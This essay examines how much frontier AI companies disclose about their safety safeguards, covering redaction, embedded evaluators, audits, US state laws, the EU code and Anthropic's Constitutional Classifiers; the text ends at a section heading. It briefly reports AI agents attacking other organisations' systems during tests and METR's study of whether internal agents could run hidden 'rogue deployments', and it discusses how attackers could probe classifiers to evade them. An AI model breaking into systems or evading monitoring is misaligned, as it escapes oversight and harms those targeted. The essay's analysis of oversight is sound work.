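Publishing the classifier's weights would help attackers most. An attacker could run the classifier on his own computer and test as many messages as he liked, without risking an account ban or being noticed by the company. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that even giving outside evaluators access to safety classifiers is risky, because the evaluators could learn about vulnerabilities that would help attackers if the information leaked. They think companies can probably manage this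 risk with legal and technical controls. Companies could not apply those controls to published weights, which anyone could download.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a counterexample, a set of models for classifying content that the company released under an open licence. Anyone can download them, but they judge content against a policy that the user supplies, so a website could use the public weights and keep its own policy private. Keeping the policy private may be enough for a forum that wants to remove insults, but it is less reassuring for biology, where attackers can guess most of the policy and could practise on their own copy of the model.

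### The reasons companies give

Companies have cited security as a reason to withhold details. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was "holding back sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards". It still outlined its use of trained refusals, automatic detection, human review and account suspensions.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is less specific about why it withholds details. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI may redact or summarise what it says about safeguards "to protect intellectual property or safety". A reader who sees a missing paragraph can't tell which reason applies. The public version of Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report has the same problem. Anthropic said the internal version contained more "information that could enable threat actors",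 proprietary information and unfinished analysis. Its February 2026 report was clearer in places, with notes attributing particular redactions to "public safety considerations".

Bug bounties have stricter terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and required a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the scheme would become a permanent private programme, with a top reward of $50,000 and the same kind of agreement. Anthropic also requires one. These agreements mainly keep flaws secret, and the security reason for doing so is strong until the company has fixed them. After that, other developers could learn from the findings with less risk.

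*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a narrower rule for redaction. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing a specific vulnerability, but details of particular classifiers could expose one. Under this rule, companies could withhold the risky passages without treating all safety work as sensitive.

Readers still have to trust that a company has redacted only what it needed to. Anthropic asked one of its Claude models to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web. Claude objected that the company had removed an incident entirely when it could have described it in general terms, and Anthropic called the criticism fair. But Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic's work. Anthropic went further with the February report's section on automated research, giving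 an outside evaluator, METR, a version with five passages that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

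## The case for a public outline and private review

METR's access to those five passages is a small example of tiered disclosure, in which a company publishes an outline of its safety architecture and shows the details only to vetted reviewers or regulators. Supporters accept that some details would help attackers, but they don't want the public to have to take a company's word for what it leaves out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which outside evaluators see information the company won't publish and then report their conclusions.

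### What the public would get

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Jacob Charnock and three others, April 2026) sorts the information developers might disclose into four categories. It covers models that a company's own staff use for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use them too.

1. Capabilities, such as how the internal models compare with the public ones and how they score on a few benchmarks.
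2. Usage, such as which tasks the models do and how long they work without a person directing them.
3. Safety mitigations, meaning which safeguards exist, how the company has tested them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
4. Governance, such as which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how staff report incidents.

Companies can prepare a public version and a private version of much of this information. A company might tell the public that it uses its models to write code and produce training data, and tell an auditor where in its training process it does so. It could also tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. Charnock and co-authors want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company starts using its models in a significantly different way.

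Within the third category, they separate alignment practices from safeguards. Alignment practices shape a model's general behavior. One example is constitutional AI, in which a company trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Safeguards catch particular violations, whether by a hostile user or a misaligned model. A description of a training method rarely exposes a particular weakness, so companies could publish their alignment practices fairly freely and keep their public accounts of safeguards general or redacted. Reviewers would get the withheld details through encrypted transfers or other secure channels that auditors already use.

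The distinction between alignment practices and safeguards is useful, but some measures are both. Training a model to refuse requests about nerve agents is an alignment practice that also works as a safeguard. A classifier is a trained model, so a paper on how a company trained it describes both a training method and a safeguard. Anthropic has published its work on Constitutional Classifiers, which is more than this rule would require.

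Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish more, in a system card covering the design, evaluation methods, governance and main hazards. They would share red-team prompts, filter thresholds and anything that explains how to get around a filter only with trusted recipients. They summarise this as "open design and closed exploit details". In their worked example, a fictional company learns that its chatbot has been giving users dangerous medical advice. It fixes the fault, then publishes a new version of the card with an identifier for the hazard, a short description, and a note on which safeguard it changed. The company keeps the full incident report internal.

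The two proposals agree on exploit details but differ on level three, which is how a safeguard is built. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish that information, while Charnock and his co-authors would mostly reserve it for reviewers. Under the system-card proposal, software would fill in the card automatically, including thresholds from the company's filter settings, so someone would have to keep those fields out of the public copy.

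People who read only the public outline can't verify it, however much the company includes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside could check. How well private reviewers can check depends on what the company lets them see.

### Three levels of access for reviewers

In their January 2026 paper on outside evaluations, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

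| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the safeguards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read the answers and the model's reasoning, switch classifiers on and off, and use versions without training to refuse | Which safeguards exist, how the filters and refusals are designed, and how well they perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | How the classifiers respond to each message | At least 20 working days |
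| AL3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Blocking thresholds, the data used in safety training, the classifiers themselves, and the rules on employees' access | More than 20 working days |

An evaluator with AL1 already has information at level four of the five levels of detail, and AL3 adds much of level five. AL1 and AL2 include the same documents on safeguards, but AL2 is more useful for testing the safeguards because the evaluator can see each classifier's response, which an attacker with an ordinary account usually can't.

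Charnock and colleagues suggested AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with much greater capabilities, and AL3 for cases such as a release that depends on the evaluators' findings. They thought companies could offer AL2 immediately, but wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Extra documents are also of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, and UK government testers and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

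### Government testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have given non-public versions of their classifiers to government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers also received details of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, information on content policies, and classifier scores. The testers found further weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

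This is the most direct evidence that private review can improve safeguards against misuse. The companies fixed problems without first having to show the public where they were. But we can't tell how much the private information helped without comparing the results with what the same testers could find from an ordinary account. Charnock and colleagues also cite the companies' own posts for the results, so the account comes from the organisations being tested.

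### METR's assessment of four companies

In the first half of 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the company used those models. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one if the company was actively investigating.

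METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public report of over 300 pages on all of them, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR. Each company could therefore get criticism specific to itself while the public got the overall findings. However, a customer choosing between the four may need the specific criticism that stayed private.

METR says its access let it reach a conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects". Its progress report doesn't mention any changes the companies made as a result of the assessment. The assessment covered the companies' own agents, so it provides little evidence about filters against misuse by customers. Still, four rivals were willing to give the same reviewer access.

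### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges came after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

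Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught such problems, because they arose earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors was a similar failure of coverage. Someone who tested only the public version of Claude would have found the filters running.

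Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

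UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the office arrangements better than the researchers' powers, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its review is probably the most relevant of these to misuse, so it is unfortunate that SecureBio has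 the weakest publication rights. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments focus on how models behave, and which safeguards apply, during training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will see selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records, and will have access to researchers who can explain them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and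 publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls well short of what Altman promised.

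It is too early to tell whether either company's arrangements will lead to better safeguards. So far, the pledges have mainly produced contracts that give outsiders more access than they had a year earlier and let some of them publish criticism the company dislikes.

### Whether the public can trust the reviewers

The public can't check whether a reviewer properly examined details that were never published. The reviewer's right to discuss redactions helps a little. If METR said that a redaction had removed the main evidence for a reassuring conclusion, readers would know to be cautious, even though they couldn't judge the evidence themselves.

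Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. This would make the public outline more useful, because readers could see what outside evaluators concluded about each claim in it. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

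Reviewers with full access can still be wrong. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in other settings, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems get more complex. A private review has fewer readers who might notice such a mistake.

Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back. Some evaluators also have other business with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is one of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter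 that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Donors support METR, which avoids this conflict, but METR still needs companies to give it access.

Private review also depends on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, employees who think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired will say less, and a reviewer who sees only documents may not know which questions to ask.

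### Proposals for independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to these objections. It proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It argues that publication alone can't do this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

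To make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties to those companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the company under audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would have the power to withdraw accreditation. The public still wouldn't see the confidential evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on one reviewer's reputation.

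Each audit would also be assigned one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence it justifies. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly, and METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears closer to this level. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so for now even a good private review depends partly on the company's honesty.

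Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, withdraw the findings when those conditions change, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. This would cost more than an annual report, but without it the public might trust a finding that was no longer true.

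Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it. Their proposal does at least include rules that would restrict organisations like their own.

### The risk of leaks

Each reviewer who holds a company's secrets gives attackers another opportunity to steal them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR said the consequences were limited, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A reviewer with confidential information from several AI companies is an attractive target, and it probably has a smaller security team than any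 of them.

In an earlier account of its precautions, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a small internal group. It said these mainly prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems, but also limit the damage any one staff member could do. Charnock and colleagues add measures for the company, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of which files an evaluator opened, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not remove them. An evaluator can also test a model or classifier through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

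None of these measures stops reviewers from remembering what they learned. Six reviewers might leak the information, but publication would certainly give it to every attacker. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit who sees level five, though it is a poor argument for full publication. It is a stronger argument for complete secrecy, but a company that shows its safeguards to nobody loses the chance to have outsiders find the faults.

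### What smaller developers would learn

A small developer learns nothing from a private report on another company's classifier. The public outline could still include some of what it needs, such as training methods and descriptions of hazards that other companies have fixed. Reviewers can also publish findings about the industry as a whole or share their tools. METR has done both, and anyone can use Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations. Hawk helps a developer test a model, but the developer still has to work out how to build the safeguards.

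Brundage and colleagues expect auditing standards to improve as auditors learn from real incidents, which could eventually spread good practice to companies that never saw the original reports. But Charnock and colleagues list as a risk that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality rules can't remove this conflict, because that same know-how is the most valuable thing a reviewer can offer a small developer with no classifier experts.

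Delayed publication might reduce the conflict. Once a company had replaced a classifier and checked that the new one didn't share the old one's blind spots, it could describe in detail how it built the old one. A small developer would get a method that was perhaps a year old, which may still be better than anything it could design alone.

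## What laws require and what they let companies withhold

The law now partly determines how much AI companies publish about their safety systems. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026, and its main duties start in 2028. In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The three state laws and the EU code all call for some kind of public outline and let companies withhold details from it, but they differ on whether anyone outside the company sees those details.

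### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover filters against ordinary scam emails. It may only partly cover filters against hacking, because a criminal who directs the model at every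 step is arguably overseeing it.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Several concern safeguards, including how the company applies them when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, how it checks that they are adequate before a release, and how it uses outsiders to test them. The company must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the company took under its framework.

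None of these requirements mentions classifiers, blocking scores or failure rates. A company could probably comply by publishing an outline at level two of the five levels of detail, and a less detailed one might be enough.

The state also receives some reports that the public can't obtain through a public-records request. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

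The quarterly summaries may not reveal much. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal models a company should disclose. The summaries also cover only internal use, so a company doesn't have to tell the state how the filters on its public products work. For safeguards against misuse by customers, SB 53 therefore requires public disclosure but not the private disclosure that a tiered system would include.

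A company may redact the documents it publishes where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the original for five years, but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Because the attorney general can enforce every specific promise in a framework, companies have a reason to keep their frameworks general.

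### One paragraph under SB 53

Suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield, drafts this paragraph for its transparency report:

> A classifier checks our model's answers for help with biological weapons and blocks any that score above 0.62. We trained it on 40,000 conversations that our biologists wrote. In tests, it caught 97% of harmful answers and blocked 2% of harmless ones. It does not yet run on an older service that 300 business customers use. An outside firm tested it for two weeks in March.

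Larkfield would struggle to justify removing the first sentence, because users whose answers disappear can guess that a filter exists. It would also have to keep some mention of the outside firm, because the report must cover the extent of outside evaluation.

Larkfield could easily justify removing the blocking score on grounds of public safety. A strict reader might doubt that this is necessary, since the number alone is of little use to an attacker, but the public loses very little either. Larkfield could also remove the sentence about training by claiming it as a trade secret, since rivals would like to know how many examples the company needed and who wrote them.

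The test results are harder to withhold. Larkfield could argue that rivals would use the figures against it, or that a 3% failure rate would encourage attackers. Neither argument is strong, and readers need the figures to judge the safeguard. But SB 53 requires the results of risk assessments without specifying that these include a classifier's error rates, so Larkfield might claim it didn't have to publish them.

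Naming the older service would tell attackers where to go, which is a good reason to hide it until the classifier runs there. But if Larkfield simply deleted the sentence, the rest of the paragraph would suggest that the classifier covers every customer. That could break the rule against misleading statements, so Larkfield would need to change the first sentence as well. The published version might read:

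> A classifier checks most of our model's answers for help with biological weapons. (We have removed the blocking score to protect public safety, and a description of the training data because it is a trade secret.) In tests, the classifier caught 97% of harmful answers and blocked 2% of harmless ones. (We have removed details of a gap in coverage to protect public safety while we close it.) An outside firm tested the classifier for two weeks in March.

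This paragraph is still useful, and most of what it omits would help attackers or rivals more than it would help the public. A court might read "necessary" more strictly or more loosely.

Larkfield also has the simpler option of not writing the paragraph. The duties to explain a removal and keep the original apply only to redactions, so a company that is vague from the start doesn't have to explain what it left out.

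### New York and Illinois

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share one core template. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced most of the text with language closer to California's. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

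The amended act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828, has the same redaction clause as SB 53, including the duties to explain redactions and to keep the original for five years. But SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the New York act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording could make it harder for Larkfield to leave its classifier out of a New York framework, although the act doesn't define "in detail".

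New York's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, and the office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over what frameworks contain. Companies covered by the New York law will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that Illinois was the first state to require them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the state Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

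In Illinois, a company must give its auditor access to the unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It can require the auditor to read them on company premises and forbid notes or copies. Neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

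The state may never see some of the material that a private auditor sees. The company sends the attorney general and the state's emergency agency the redacted copy of the report, and if they ask to see the report, the company can redact that version too.

The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports. That section includes the rules on redaction, so an auditor could object that a redaction wasn't necessary. But the auditor doesn't have to test whether a classifier works. Larkfield could pass the audit with a poor classifier if it made only modest promises in its framework and kept them.

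### The EU Code of Practice

The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are legally binding. According to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

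Each company that signs the code writes a framework with a high-level description of its safeguards, including which ones it would need at each level of risk. Before it puts a model on the market, it must also give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe all the safety mitigations in place, how they meet the code's requirements, and their limitations. It must include the results of every evaluation relevant to the model's serious risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

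The company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it, so it can't withhold trade secrets, although the AI Act obliges the office to keep them confidential. Larkfield would have to describe its classifier to the AI Office and include the gap in coverage among the limitations. It probably wouldn't have to hand over its blocking score or training examples, since the chapter calls for a description of safeguards but not for level-five detail.

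The public gets much less, because the code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Of the four, the code comes closest to tiered disclosure, with the regulator as the vetted reviewer. How well this works depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports critically. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the drafting chairs warned that the office needed many more staff and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

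| Law | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get | What the company may withhold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; report with each new model | State: summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | From public documents: whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | $1 million per violation |
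| New York RAISE Act | Framework "in detail"; report with each new model | State: summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Same grounds as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework; report with each new model; redacted audit report | State: summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours; redacted audit report. Auditor: unredacted documents | Same grounds as California, including from the state's copy of the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
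| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | AI Office: full Model Report | From the AI Office: only what national security law requires. From the public: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | None in the code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether trade secrets could empty the state laws

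Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argued that companies could comply fully with laws like these and still leave the public uninformed. He was writing about bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois, before any of the three current laws took its final form.

Hattingh starts from the broad legal definition of a trade secret. Almost any information can qualify if the company keeps it confidential and it has commercial value because rivals don't know it. This can include training data, research ideas, and even knowledge of what doesn't work. His example is a new and efficient safety test that a rival could copy as soon as it knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully remove the whole description, and the public would have no way to judge whether the test was any good.

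Companies might also claim trade secrets that a court would reject. Judges usually rule on such a claim only after someone challenges it, and the bills included no procedure for doing so. A company embarrassed by a weak safeguard could call the details a trade secret and expect no challenge.

Hattingh proposed barring companies from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. Companies could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety. Hattingh also proposed letting the attorney general review redactions and contest them, after hearing the company's side.

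None of the three states adopted either change. He noted that every bill he examined except California's would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted framework. The laws New York and Illinois enacted do not include that right, though a court could presumably order a company to produce the original in a lawsuit.

The exceptions have a reasonable defence. Even Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that the law has good reasons to protect them. A company that had to publish its best safety methods might invest less in developing them. The exceptions also have limits. A company may redact only what is necessary, and what remains must not mislead readers. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A company that removed half of its framework would attract attention from journalists and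 rivals as well as the attorney general.

These limits probably prevent the most blatant abuses. They are less effective when a company gives a plausible reason for withholding a single paragraph, because nobody outside the company can check that reason against the missing text. Illinois's auditors will be able to do so from 2028, but Hattingh doubted that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes. The EU's approach addresses his objection better, at least for the regulator, because a company can keep its secrets from rivals while sharing them with the AI Office.

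For safeguards against misuse, however, the trade-secret exception may matter less than how little the laws require companies to publish. Larkfield doesn't need an exception to withhold details that California doesn't require it to disclose. Hattingh's public-interest rule would limit what companies can remove from a framework, but he acknowledges that they would still have a lot of freedom over what to include in the first place.

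He also worried that generous exceptions would be difficult to reverse. The US constitution protects trade secrets as property, so a law that forces a company to reveal them may count as a taking. Courts then ask whether the company had good reason to expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government under a promise of confidentiality, but not data it submitted later, when that promise was no longer in the law. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. No one had explicitly promised the companies secrecy, but the law had traditionally allowed it.

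If AI companies get used to unlimited protection for trade secrets, they could make a similar argument against a stricter law in ten years. New York may have reduced this risk by warning companies that its new office can add publication requirements.

### The first year of SB 53

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. There is still little public evidence that the law has changed this.

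In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examine how California should put the law into practice. They describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. They count the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation, and expect these choices to shape how the state manages risk for years. They also say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. (One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' private reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to comply with the law.)

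The documents that companies published in 2026 vary widely. Anthropic's February risk report includes the kind of notes on redactions that SB 53 requires, while Google DeepMind's April framework contains little on the safeguards themselves. This difference cannot be attributed to the law, since Anthropic published detailed accounts of its classifiers before SB 53 existed.

The first official reports under SB 53 are due from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents, the attorney general will report on disclosures by employees, and the Department of Technology will recommend any changes to the law's definitions. These reports may not show whether the published frameworks are detailed enough to be useful, because the law doesn't require any of the three to assess that.

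Verification also looks weak for misuse safeguards. California can penalise a false statement about a classifier, but SB 53 gives officials no routine way to find out that it is false, so they would have to rely on an employee or an outside researcher to tell them. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks who report a violation to the attorney general.

### The confidential federal framework

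Federal policy is more secretive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August but was still keeping it confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal whether a company took part.

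Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The public can't tell what this means, because it doesn't know what the government tested or what result would have caused concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

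A Semafor columnist reported in August that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't plan to publish the details. He accepted part of the criticism, noting that the United States doesn't approve medicines or test car safety by secret methods. But he thought the critics were wrong to suspect that the government was hiding something important, because the science of testing AI models, which he compared to aviation in the 1920s, is too young for there to be much to hide. He thought the tests mainly give the government early notice of what new models can do, possibly including offensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

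The government has good reason to keep some test results secret. If a model can find a serious weakness in widely used software, the government needs time to get it fixed before it becomes public. Publishing the exact test questions could also make the tests less useful, because companies could train their models to pass them. But neither concern explains why the government can't say which companies took part, which risks it tests for, or what happens when a model does badly. The columnist's claim that there is little to hide also makes it harder to justify hiding the whole framework.

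California's SB 53 may make some of this public. A large developer's transparency report has to cover the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. If that phrase includes federal testers, a company that took part in federal testing might have to disclose it, unless it redacted the information to protect national security or comply with federal law.

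## Does knowing the design help people get past AI safeguards?

A company that redacts details of its safeguards to protect public safety, as SB 53 allows, assumes that attackers would do better if they knew the design. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide the best available test of that assumption. Anthropic has published the method, the results of several large attempts to defeat it, and a successor with its own results. People attacked versions of the system both before and after the design became public.

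### How written rules become a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic turns a list of rules into a filter. The list, called a constitution, is written in ordinary English and names kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

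A version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse writes a large number of questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes the cases where Claude still refused. Software translates and rewords what remains, or rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teaming system generates more attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary messages from contractors and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the combined data. The output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, and can stop it before it is finished.

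Including examples based on the rules about harmless content made the classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because they learned the boundary between harmless and harmful content more precisely. The company can also adapt the method quickly by changing a rule and generating new examples, without collecting them by hand.

### What Anthropic published and withheld

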